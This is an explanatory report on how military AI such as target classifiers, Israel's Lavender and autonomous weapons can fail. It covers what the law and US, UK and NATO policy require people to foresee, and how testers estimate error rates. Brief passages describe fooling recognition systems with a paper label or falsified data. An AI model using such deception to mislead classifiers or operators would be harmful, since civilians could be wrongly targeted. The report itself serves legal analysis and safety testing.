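# Explaining and Predicting Failures in Military AI: What Operators and Courts Need and What Can Be Delivered

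## Military AI and the meaning of explanation, prediction and failure

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise take human judgement, such as finding vehicles in aerial pictures, translating intercepted calls, scheduling repairs, proposing targets, or steering a missile over the last stretch of its flight. Much of it has nothing to do with weapons. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a survey by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists logistics and training alongside intelligence and command. Lawyers and officers worry most about the uses that can end in an attack. In those uses, the people responsible for a system often cannot predict when it will be wrong or explain afterwards why it was.

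How bad this is depends on how engineers built the software. In a rules-based system, they write the conditions themselves, such as a rule that any object emitting a signal in a certain radio band should be treated as a radar. Cummings (2026), in a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, estimates that the vast majority of AI in weapons is still rules-based. But developers are working hard to introduce deep networks, which are many-layered models whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data.

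### Systems that advise and systems that attack

A decision-support system gives assessments or recommendations to a person, who then decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes several. MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir, combines satellite, radar and other feeds and picks out objects in them. Lavender, an Israeli system, scores people using phone metadata, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and proposes those with the highest scores for possible attack. Outsiders know about Lavender mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Lavender's companion system, Gospel, proposes buildings and other structures. Israel says that a human operator must approve every strike.

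An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. As the philosopher Nathan Wood notes in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), weapons that fit this definition have existed for decades, and many contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for example, homes in on radar emissions. States are still negotiating an official definition in the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The group's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target". No treaty is near. In November 2026 a UN conference did not agree on a mandate to negotiate one, with the United States and Russia opposed, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate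 on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Some products can operate as either piloted or autonomous weapons. The Ukrainian firm TAF Drones sells a module that takes over a piloted drone's final approach if jamming cuts the pilot's radio link.

### What a deep network does with a picture

Suppose a reconnaissance drone photographs a stretch of road, and a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) labels each vehicle "missile launcher" or "other". An operator looks at the picture with a box around each supposed launcher and passes the credible ones to a commander, who can order a strike. This is a decision-support system. If the same classifier is installed unchanged in a munition that dives at whatever is labelled "missile launcher", it becomes part of an autonomous weapon.

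The picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. A typical first layer multiplies small patches of the grid by its weights, adds up the products and sets negative sums to zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, and so on, often through dozens of layers. The last layer produces a score for each label. A standard formula then converts the scores to figures between 0 and 1. If the scores are *a* for "launcher" and *b* for "other", the figure for "launcher" is e^a / (e^a + e^b). The program reports the label with the larger figure. The arithmetic does not guarantee that this figure is an accurate probability, or that vehicles with a figure of 0.8 turn out to be launchers eight times in ten.

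The network learns to recognize a launcher from labeled pictures, not from a description of one. People collect the pictures and label them by hand. A training procedure then repeatedly compares the network's output with those labels and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

The classifier can label a fuel tanker a launcher (a false positive) or label a launcher "other" (a false negative). Raising the score required for the "launcher" label reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Wood assumes that armed forces acting in good faith will set their systems to avoid false positives and accept more false negatives. But a commander who has just lost people to a missed launcher may want the opposite setting.

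### Six words that policy texts run together

Governments ask for military AI that is transparent, explainable, predictable and so on, often in one breath. The words name different things.

| Word | Meaning | A question about the launcher classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Access to facts about a system: its data, design, tests and current activity | May the reviewers look at the training pictures? |
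| Explainability | The possibility of saying why the system produced a particular output | What in this picture led to the label "launcher"? |
| Understandability | How well a given person can grasp what the system does and why | Can this operator follow that account? |
| Predictability | How well people can foresee what the system will do in given conditions | What label will a fuel tanker get at dusk? |
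| Reliability | How consistently the system does its job | How often is the label right? |
| Traceability | The ability to reconstruct from records which data, model version, settings and people led to an outcome | Which version of the network was running that morning? |

Transparency has the least settled meaning of these terms. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, shows that some governments use it to mean disclosure to other states, while others mean only that their own officers can find out how a system works. The US National Academies, which she cites, distinguish two forms of transparency within the military sense. One is a display that lets the operator follow the system's actions in real time, and the other is an explanation afterwards of the reasons for those actions.

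Access to a model's internals is of little use on its own. Sheh and Monteath (2026) observe in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that one can print out every weight and intermediate result of a deep network. This makes the calculation completely transparent, but the printout is useless to a reader except for trivial problems. Kroll objects in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that people can always understand software at a higher level, through its design, goals, inputs, outputs and outcomes. That is surely right for a payroll program. The launcher classifier's goal is also clear enough, but a record of its inputs and outputs covers only the pictures that someone has tried.

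The central reference for two of the six words is a UNIDIR study, *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020). A "black box" is a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose internal process is not. Holland Michel prefers "understandability" to "explainability" because, in a passage that Marijan quotes, it covers the technical side "while also accounting for the human subject's capacity for understanding". The term also avoids suggesting that the machine is an agent giving its reasons. An account that satisfies the engineer who trained the classifier may mean nothing to a tired corporal, so understandability depends on both the system and the person. UNIDIR's later digest of its own research, *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), therefore states that neither quality is static or universally measurable.

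A system is technically predictable if it behaves in the field as it did in testing, and operationally predictable if its users can anticipate what it will do on a particular mission. Holland Michel gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. The drone may work flawlessly, but no one outside can say which way it will turn, because no one knows what the tunnels look like. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels, and that what matters is whether people can predict the behaviour *given* a certain input. This seems right as a standard for engineers, but a commander also has to forecast the inputs, some of which the enemy chooses.

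Reliability is different from predictability, and the International Committee of the Red Cross asks for both in a working paper addressed to the UN expert group, which calls for "adequately predictable and reliable" systems (ICRC, 2026). A classifier that fails every evening when the light fades is predictable, but it is useless at that time of day. A classifier can also be reliable without being predictable, if it rarely errs but its errors follow no pattern that would let anyone foresee the next one.

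A system can also be predictable without being explainable. Suppose test crews discover that the launcher classifier always labels long vehicles under camouflage netting as launchers. Even if they don't know which weights cause the error, they can describe it on a card, and operators can discount the label whenever they notice netting. Wood compares this to handling animals in combat roles, where a handler can know very well what a dog will do without being able to say why. Wood thinks that knowing when a simpler autonomous weapon works and when it does not is enough to use it responsibly.

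A system can also be explainable without being predictable. Suppose each of fifty drones follows three written rules: keep your distance, follow your nearest neighbour, and turn towards heat. An investigator could fully explain every drone's every turn from the flight log. Yet small gusts and chance encounters add up, and nobody could have predicted where the swarm would be after ten minutes. Spazian and colleagues warn of such hidden interactions, between the parts of one system or between several systems, which can set off feedback loops that no designer intended.

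Traceability is a weaker requirement than explainability. Marijan cites an Israeli colonel who was sometimes satisfied with "traceability, not explainability", meaning that he wanted to follow and monitor the critical parts of the process without knowing what every "neuron" was doing. Good records can show, for example, that version 12 of a classifier processed a picture at 06:14 and that a named operator approved the result, but not why the classifier mistook a tanker for a launcher.

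### Three levels of failure

"The AI failed" can mean at least three things. The output may be wrong, as when the system misidentifies a tanker. A person may make a wrong decision because of that output, as when a commander orders a strike on the tanker. The decision may lead to harm that nobody intended or that the law forbids, such as the deaths of the driver and people at the roadside.

Any of these can occur without the others. An alert operator may reject a false launcher label, so that no harm results. Or the classifier may label a real launcher correctly, and the strike may kill a family next door whom the classifier did not detect because it was built to label vehicles. A government therefore cannot measure how much harm a system does by counting wrong labels, though the count is a sensible place to start.

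In an interview for Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, Holland Michel describes how the levels connect. A reconnaissance drone receives bad or deliberately falsified data and rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. The soldiers who act on that rating have no sign that it is faulty, and perhaps no time to check. Wood and colleagues add that a system for sorting intelligence and a system for nominating targets can make the same mistake with the same inaccuracy, but the consequences differ because a target nomination is much closer to a strike.

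With an autonomous weapon, the middle level shifts to an earlier human decision. No one reviews the label before the munition dives, so the decision that can go wrong is the decision to launch it at that place and time.

Even a "wrong output" can be hard to identify. Whether a vehicle was a launcher is a physical fact that someone can in principle check. Lavender's scores rank people by how likely they are to pose a threat, and it is much harder to say what observation would prove such a score wrong.

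### Failure without a fault in the code

When ordinary software gives a wrong result, a programmer can usually find the line of code that caused it, but the launcher classifier's code may have no such line. It multiplies, adds and compares correctly, and the training procedure fit the classifier to the training pictures, as its programmers intended.

Suppose that all the training pictures of launchers came from one desert exercise, while the pictures of ordinary lorries came from paved roads. The network can then separate the two labels by the sand as well as by the launch tube, and nothing in training favours the tube. It performs well in tests on more pictures from the same exercise, but when the army uses it in a country of wet fields, it labels launchers as "other".

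Specialists call such a gap between the data of development and the data of use *distribution shift*. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a second study for UNIDIR, writes that a system must collect data that are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data used to develop and test it, and that war makes each of these harder to achieve. Fog and dust degrade images. Enemies also interfere on purpose, and simple methods can work. Popular Science describes an experiment in which an object-recognition program identified an apple as an iPod because it had a paper label reading "iPod" stuck on it. It also describes a 2020 sales demonstration of an algorithm for telling military from civilian vehicles, in which the video marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

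More training data help only if they are more varied. The maker of the South Korean anti-tank missile Cheongeom advertises an algorithm trained on over 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this would amount to between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film, and ask whether that is enough for a weapon meant to destroy vehicles and probably kill the people inside. The comparison is a little unfair because well-chosen stills show far more varied scenes than continuous footage, as they partly concede. But the frame count alone is not enough to judge the training data, because their adequacy also depends on how many seasons, landscapes, camera angles and types of vehicle the frames contain.

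In its press release for the 2021 study, UNIDIR quotes Holland Michel as calling the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Only some failures are unforeseeable, however. If tests show that a camera confuses trees with people, soldiers can watch for that error; the dangerous errors are those that never came up in a test. Even when people can't foresee a particular error, they can estimate how often errors occur, as insurers do with house fires, but only if future conditions resemble past ones, which may not be true in war.

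### Four people and their questions

The *weapons reviewer* examines a system before the armed forces adopt it, as treaty law requires of many states. The reviewer needs to know under what conditions the classifier will do what its makers promise, and how it will fail outside them. Spazian and colleagues recommend that the reviewer identify the factors that can cause failure, model their effects, and check whether the training and test environments closely match the places of intended use. The reviewer has time and may have access to the developer, but has only a general idea of the future battlefield.

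The *commander* knows the place and the enemy, and has to decide whether to use the system at all. To do so, the commander needs to predict what the system will do at a particular place and time, and what it is likely to get wrong. Prediction also requires some understanding of the system. Article 36, a British advocacy group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, argues that users who do not sufficiently understand a weapon lose the ability to predict what it will do.

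The *operator* has to decide whether the object boxed on the screen is really a launcher, and may have only seconds to do it. General facts about the classifier help only if they bear on that image. Maaike Verbruggen, a researcher on military AI whom Popular Science interviewed, doubts that a soldier can judge a recommendation without some idea of the reasons for it. Wood doubts that explanations help much at that moment, because short ones leave out the factors that matter and full ones take too long to read. Experiments can settle this disagreement better than argument.

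The *investigator or judge* works after the harm is done and needs to know why the system produced its output and what the people involved could have known. Wood's case for prediction without explanation is weakest here, and he grants that explanations are valuable for troubleshooting. Marijan holds that accountability after the event requires some explainability, to establish whether the system malfunctioned or a person was to blame. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* goes further, arguing that under the law of war the legality of an act frequently depends on whether the explanation offered for it is true. A merely plausible explanation is therefore not enough. Preventing a repeat takes more than an explanation of the one image. Sheh and Monteath imagine a military robot that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. Its overseers would want to know which features of the turtle caused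 the error and what in the training data gave those features their weight, because that would suggest where else the robot will make the same mistake.

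## What law and military policy require people to know before use

No treaty on the law of war mentions artificial intelligence, so older rules determine what weapons reviewers and commanders must know. The main source is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires anyone who plans an attack to target only combatants and military objectives (distinction), to hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive (proportionality), and to take care to spare civilians (precautions). Article 36 requires states to review new weapons before adopting them. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts the three duties on attack as customary law and reviews its weapons under its own policy.

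None of these rules requires anyone to explain a machine's output. They do require forecasts, and each duty requires a different one.

### What each duty requires people to foresee

To apply the principle of distinction, Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and Article 50 requires them to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Neither article sets a percentage for how certain they must be. A commander who relies on the launcher classifier has to judge how often a vehicle it labels "missile launcher" will be something else, and cannot do so from test results alone.

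Suppose a classifier finds 95% of launchers and mislabels 2% of all other vehicles as launchers. On a road with 40 launchers among 200 vehicles, it will correctly label about 38 launchers and mislabel about 3 other vehicles, so roughly one in thirteen of the vehicles it labels as launchers is something else. On a road with 4 launchers among 200 vehicles, it will label about 4 launchers and 4 other vehicles, so about half its launcher labels are wrong, even though its error rates are the same. The commander therefore needs the classifier's error rates in conditions like those at hand and a rough idea of how many of the vehicles are launchers, neither of which is an explanation of the classifier's output.

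Lavender's scores are harder to verify. An operator can see a launch tube in a picture, but no picture of a person shows whether a threat score is right. Even with a well-measured error rate of 10%, the operator does not know which scores are wrong. If the phone records and contacts behind a score are available, checking them is feasible, and the duty to verify seems to require it. The operator needs to know the grounds for the particular score, which is a kind of explanation.

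Proportionality requires a forecast. Article 51 prohibits an attack that "may be expected to cause" civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage anticipated. A commander firing an ordinary shell estimates who is near the aiming point. If the munition instead searches twenty square kilometres for launchers, the commander has to estimate who is near any vehicle it might select, including tankers it might mistake for launchers. For that estimate, the commander needs to know the limits on where and how long the munition searches and which objects it is known to confuse, but not why it assigns each label. The commander must still judge how many deaths would be excessive for one launcher, and no test of the classifier informs that judgement.

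Sometimes software also estimates the number of civilians. A figure of "3" is of little use until the commander knows what it counts. It could be the people a drone camera saw in the yard, or the people who probably live in the house. An engineer can tell which from the system's design, without examining the network's internals.

Article 57, on precautions, obliges planners to choose the means and methods that will minimize civilian harm. This duty can weigh against choosing a system that operators understand. Suppose two classifiers are available, and the opaque one mistakes half as many tankers for launchers as the one whose workings an operator can follow. The duty then favors the opaque one, unless operators catch enough of the other's extra errors to make up the difference. Article 57 also obliges people to cancel an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military. To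 do that, they need some sign that something is wrong while they can still act. Once a munition is in its dive, there may be no time left to act, so the commander has to know enough at launch.

The strongest case for requiring explanation comes from weapons review. Under Article 36, a state must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use "in some or all circumstances", so it must foresee the weapon's behaviour before anyone knows where it will be used. Tests cover only the circumstances that someone thought to include. If an analysis of the network showed that the launcher classifier relies on desert sand, the reviewer could predict its failure in wet fields without testing it there. A trial in a wet field would reveal the same failure, probably more convincingly, but only if someone thought to run one.

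### The American directive

The United States has the most detailed public rules. The Congressional Research Service (2026) traces them to a directive that Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in November 2012. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), no country had published such a detailed policy before. The Department of Defense revised the directive in January 2023. It is titled *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) but is better known as Directive 3000.09.

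The directive requires designers to provide "appropriate" versions of several things. Its one-line clause on explanation requires the technology and its data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Because the technology must be explainable *by* people, the clause does not require a machine to explain itself. Those people must be able to explain the technology and its data sources, not each output. An engineer who can describe the launcher classifier's training pictures, structure and tests arguably satisfies the clause, even if nobody can say why the classifier labelled one tanker a launcher. The directive defines neither "explainable" nor "relevant personnel", and it allows the whole requirement to be stricter or looser depending on the possible consequences of an unintended engagement.

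A separate clause of the directive covers the operator's interface. Its stated purpose is to let operators make informed decisions about engaging targets. The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", give them "transparent feedback on system status", and provide a clear way to switch the system's functions on and off. The directive gives the example of an interface that clearly indicates which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. An operator must therefore be able to see that the classifier is running and know how to switch it off, but the clause does not require the display to explain why there is a box around a vehicle.

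The directive is far more demanding about behaviour. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated in realistic surroundings, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or obtain further input from the operator. Before a new autonomous weapon goes into service, three senior officials must verify that a system exists to detect changes in environment, data inputs and use, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Their checklist repeats the interface requirements but omits the word "explainable". It does refer to the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which, "Traceable", calls for personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology.

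The directive does not set an acceptable failure rate. It defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee the setting of minimum thresholds. Its definition of failure is usefully broad, covering those caused by decoys, jamming, human error and unanticipated battlefield situations as well as coding errors. Mislabelling a tanker because of its camouflage netting therefore counts as a failure, even if the code ran as written.

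A semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only the targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, does not need the senior review, nor do several kinds of supervised defensive system. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. It is uncertain whether the drones may then search for individual tanks and still count as semi-autonomous. The directive's glossary excludes general classes of target from the meaning of a specific group, so the munition that attacks whatever the classifier labels "missile launcher" is an autonomous weapon and needs the senior review.

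The deputy secretary can grant a waiver on request in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch criticized the 2023 text for keeping waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous, but credited it with adding design constraints. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver and give the reasons and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

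A larger gap is that the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. A decision-support system like Lavender would probably fall outside its clauses on testing and interfaces, though the department's AI principles would still apply. Just Security raises a similar doubt about whether the directive covers software agents that plan operations and propose courses of action to commanders.

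### The 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and therefore whether the clauses on explanation and interfaces are still the same as in 2023.

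The memorandum shows what the administration wants from an update. It requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as performing as required "without failure, under given conditions". Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, even outside the intended operating conditions. This is difficult for a deep network. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it. The memorandum does not use the words "transparent", "auditable" or "explainable". The Pentagon could comply with the memorandum whether it keeps or drops the 2023 clause.

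Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write the existing review into law, require records of target selection "data and logic", and set up a repository of failures and near misses. The data is straightforward to record, but it is much less clear what would count as a record of the "logic" when a deep network selects the target, since a full printout of the network's arithmetic would satisfy the wording without helping anyone understand the selection. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon.

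Liang also notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds. The Senate draft would make that office responsible for ensuring that these weapons function as anticipated. The cut seems odd if the government is going to rely on tested behaviour instead of explanation.

### British and NATO rules

British policy covers military AI in general, so it also applies to decision-support software. According to The Cove, a professional development site of the Australian Army, the rulebook is Joint Service Publication 936 (version 1.1, November 2024), which requires "appropriate human oversight". The underlying policy is the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). Its "Understanding" principle requires the relevant people to appropriately understand AI systems *and their outputs*, and requires designers to build in the means for them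 to do so.

This is broader than the American clause, which concerns technologies and data sources. But the ministry concedes that some machine learning systems are hard to explain fully. It accepts an audit of either the system or its outputs, provided the audit satisfies the people formally accountable. An official could read that as permission to rely on good test results.

NATO adopted its *Principles of Responsible Use of AI in Defence* in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024. The Cove quotes them as requiring "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Under the principle of "Explainability and Traceability", the allies commit to AI that is appropriately understandable and transparent, through review methods, sources and procedures. These are political commitments that each ally carries out in its own way.

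The word "appropriate" appears in all of these texts. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations in 2016 described the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" as deliberately vague, because the right level varies with the weapon and its surroundings. That is a fair reason not to write one number into a general policy, but it doesn't justify leaving the number out of the review of a particular weapon.

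### From "explainable" to "anticipated and controlled"

The UN expert group in Geneva works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In 2023 they instructed the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The Dutch chair then proposed a draft and revised it after each round. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions from November 2024, March 2025 and May 2025, and further proposals from September 2025.

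The standard in an earlier draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) was that effects should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. By 18 December 2025, the group had provisionally settled on different wording: states should ensure that the effects of an autonomous weapon "can be adequately anticipated and controlled by those responsible for their use". The draft also prohibits using such a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances.

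The earlier term, "explainable," would have required a state with an opaque weapon to show more than its test results. Under the December wording, the state can comply by narrowing the mission. The draft lists limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. A navy might anticipate the effects of an opaque anti-ship weapon quite well if it released the weapon for ten minutes over empty sea, but the same weapon could fail the requirement in a busy strait. The draft's requirement therefore applies to the weapon and its use together, which is closer to how the law on attacks has always worked.

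Much of the rest of the draft concerns what people need to know. States should test weapons, including through realistic simulations, so that people understand their capabilities and limitations in expected use. They should also review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon selects targets, provide "understandable human-machine interfaces", and take measures against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubt. The draft no longer includes the words "explainable" and "traceable". Removing "traceable" is harder to defend, because the draft also obliges states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents, and investigators cannot do much without records.

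The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair later told delegates, according to a United Nations transcript. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) said the convention's 128 parties had agreed on the basic elements for defining these weapons and their use. How much they agreed on is open to argument, as the subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), "Consensus Without Agreement?", suggests. Turkey was ready to join the consensus only on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript, and it put on record its own reading of the paragraphs that contain "must". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) holds that the report does not reflect all the progress made but is a sufficient basis for negotiating a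 treaty. These reactions concern the report's legal weight and do not settle whether the December formula on anticipated and controlled effects survived word for word.

On 21 November 2026, according to Jurist, the convention's review conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument, rather than opening treaty negotiations. States will decide afterwards whether the instrument will be binding. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but this was not enough under the consensus rule. For at least the next two years, existing legal duties and each country's own policy will determine what a commander has to know.

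### Is tested reliability enough?

Nathan Wood broadly accepts that people who use a weapon need to know how it behaves, but not why. He compares them to animal handlers. He also warns that explanations can do harm, because users may think they can rely less carefully on a system that gives reasons, whether or not the reasons are good. He would prefer armed forces to work on how people and machines perform together. There is plenty of precedent for using weapons this way. For example, a pilot needs to know that a missile's seeker loses its target against bright cloud, and at what range, but not why it does.

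The pilot's knowledge, however, depends on engineers who understand the device's physics and can work out how it will behave against backgrounds they never tested. With a deep network, people have little beyond test results to go on. In *Algorithmic Fog of War* (2021), Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers accept that the law of war does not regulate opaque AI as such. But they follow a weapon from development through deployment to the aftermath, and find that a lack of foreseeability and explainability hinders key legal duties. In their view, using a fully opaque system could therefore be unlawful. They urge states to build in interpretability during development and to consider seriously the balance between transparency and performance.

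Their argument is strongest against a system that people can neither explain nor predict, because such a system is hard to reconcile with any of the legal duties that govern attacks. It is weaker against a system that is opaque but well tested for a narrow use, and the duty to minimize civilian harm may even favour using such a system.

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a prohibition on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It reasons that whoever launches an autonomous weapon does not choose the exact target, time or place of the strike, because something in the surroundings triggers it. The user of an anti-radiation missile can specify the trigger, which is a radar signal in a certain band. But if the weapon relies on a learned classifier, nobody can list everything that would trigger it, and tests only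 sample the possibilities.

Wood's side can answer that a user can limit where the weapon operates instead of explaining what would trigger it. Over open sea, with no civilian vessel in range, it hardly matters what else a classifier might mistake for a warship. This answer also works in some deserts. In a town, where a delivery van or an ambulance may come into the camera's view, the possible triggers matter a great deal, and the Red Cross has the stronger argument.

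Human Rights Watch raises a different objection, which more testing would not answer. *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argues that proportionality requires human judgement and cannot be reduced to weighing quantities. A classifier can identify launchers correctly 999 times in 1,000 without helping to decide whether destroying a particular launcher is worth the lives of people nearby. Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that a commander makes that decision at launch, and that the weapon only has to behave as the commander foresaw. This reply works only while the commander's understanding of the area remains accurate. If a munition circles for an hour and a school bus arrives in the forty-fifth minute, the commander's judgement is out of date. That is a stronger argument for short missions and a working abort channel than for explanation.

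The Lieber Institute's demand for true explanations also bears on the commander, who needs a true reason before attacking. But the reason for a *decision* is not the same thing as the cause of an *output*. Suppose a commander says: "In these conditions fewer than one label in fifty was wrong, and I could see the launch tube in the picture." That is a true and complete reason for striking, and it explains nothing about the network. The trouble starts when the human adds no evidence, because the reason for the attack is then simply the label or the score, and nobody can vouch for it beyond its average. (Who answers for such an attack in court is a separate matter.)

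Knowing how a system behaves appears to satisfy the duties that apply before an attack if the conditions of use match those of the tests and a person can check an output against something other than the output itself. An armed force can find out whether both conditions are met. If either is not, the force needs to know more about what drives the system or should not use it there.

### Requirements that a tester could check

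The legal duties and policies lead to requirements that a system can meet or fail. Each armed force has to set its own pass marks before it sees the results.

1. The developer states the conditions of use in terms that a soldier can check on the spot, such as daylight, dry ground and a steep camera angle. The reviewer confirms that tests covered every combination the statement allows.
2. For each combination, testers report how often the system labels something else as a target and how often it misses a target. They use the settings intended for the field and pictures that the developer never had.
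3. Commanders who have completed the training predict what the system will do with new cases, decoys included. Their predictions match its actual outputs at least as often as the pass mark requires.
4. In trials with jamming and countermeasures, an autonomous weapon stays within the area and time that the commander set, and it breaks off within a stated number of seconds after an order to stop.
5. When testers take the system outside its stated conditions without warning, the crew notices in a stated share of cases, early enough to cancel.
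6. If an operator cannot check an output by looking at the target, as with a threat score for a person, the display presents the evidence behind it. Testers confirm that the output changes when they remove that evidence.
7. For any past engagement picked at random, an investigator can recover the input, the version of the model, its settings and the names of the people who approved the attack.
8. After any retraining, testers repeat the measurements before the new version goes into use.

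## Estimating how often a system will fail before it is fielded

A pass mark is useful only if testers can estimate the failure rate it refers to. For the launcher classifier, they do this by running it on pictures of vehicles whose identity they know. They define the conditions of use, sample pictures from those conditions, score the classifier's labels, state how uncertain the score is, and limit use to the conditions they tested.

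### Choosing what to test

The number of combinations to test grows quickly. If the army wants to use the classifier in three kinds of light, on four kinds of ground, from three camera angles, and on vehicles with and without netting, there are 72 combinations. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) acknowledges in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live testing of every combat scenario "is simply not feasible". It recommends experimental design, in which testers vary several conditions at once so that a few trials show the effect of each. It also recommends simulation, as long as testers keep comparing the simulated results with physical ones.

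With most machines, testers can calculate performance between the conditions they tested. If they know a lorry's braking distance at 40 and 60 kilometres an hour, they can work out the distance at 50. Guidance from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, OUSD(R&E), warns that machine learning lacks the theory to justify this, and that small changes in the input often change the output chaotically. Test results are still some guide to untested conditions. A classifier that works at noon and at four o'clock will usually work at two, but testers have to check that instead of calculating it.

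Within each combination, the pictures should be a random sample of what the drone will see. If photographers pick the clear views, the score applies only to clear views. A random sample of 10,000 pictures might include three ambulances, far too few to show how the classifier labels them, so testers have to collect more pictures of rare vehicles and give each one less weight in the average.

### Why most flags can be wrong

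Suppose 10,000 vehicles use a road and 100 of them are launchers. The classifier finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other vehicles. It therefore flags 90 launchers, misses 10, and wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 other vehicles. Of its 288 flags, 90 are right, so its precision (the share of flags that are right) is about 31%.

The classifier still labels 97.9% of all the vehicles correctly. A program that never flagged anything would label 99% correctly, so overall accuracy is close to useless here. Testers instead need to report both the share *d* of launchers found and the share *f* of other vehicles wrongly flagged. On a road where launchers make up a share *s* of the vehicles, the precision is *sd* / (*sd* + (1 − *s*)*f*).

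The formula can also show how low the error rate must be. For nine flags in ten to be right on this road, the classifier could wrongly flag only 10 of the 9,900 other vehicles, or about 1 in 1,000. A 2% error rate is about twenty times too high, even though it sounds low.

The 2% is an estimate. If it comes from 20 wrong flags among 1,000 test vehicles, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%. Precision on the road could then be from 23% to 41%, even if the 90% is exactly right.

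### What a test without failures proves

Suppose an improved classifier makes no wrong flags at all in *n* trials. Its true error rate need not be zero, because it may have been lucky. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

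Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Testers can state with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*.

To show that a classifier's error rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without an error. If the classifier makes one error, they need about 4,700 trials in total. They can't discard the error and start again, because anyone who restarts often enough will eventually get an error-free run.

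At the other extreme, a single successful demonstration rules out only error rates above 95%. This bound comes from the exact equation, because the approximation fails for such a small number of trials.

Proving the rate separately for each of the 72 combinations would take 216,000 trials. If testers instead spread 3,000 trials evenly, each combination gets about 42, and 42 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate for that combination is below about 7%. The classifier could therefore pass the test and still be dangerous around netted vehicles at dusk.

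### Thirty sites are not three thousand trials

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but test pictures rarely are. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 100 pictures from each of 30 sites. Pictures from one site share the same soil, weather and camera, and often the same lorries. If the classifier gets the first fifty right, the next fifty add little information because it will probably get them right too.

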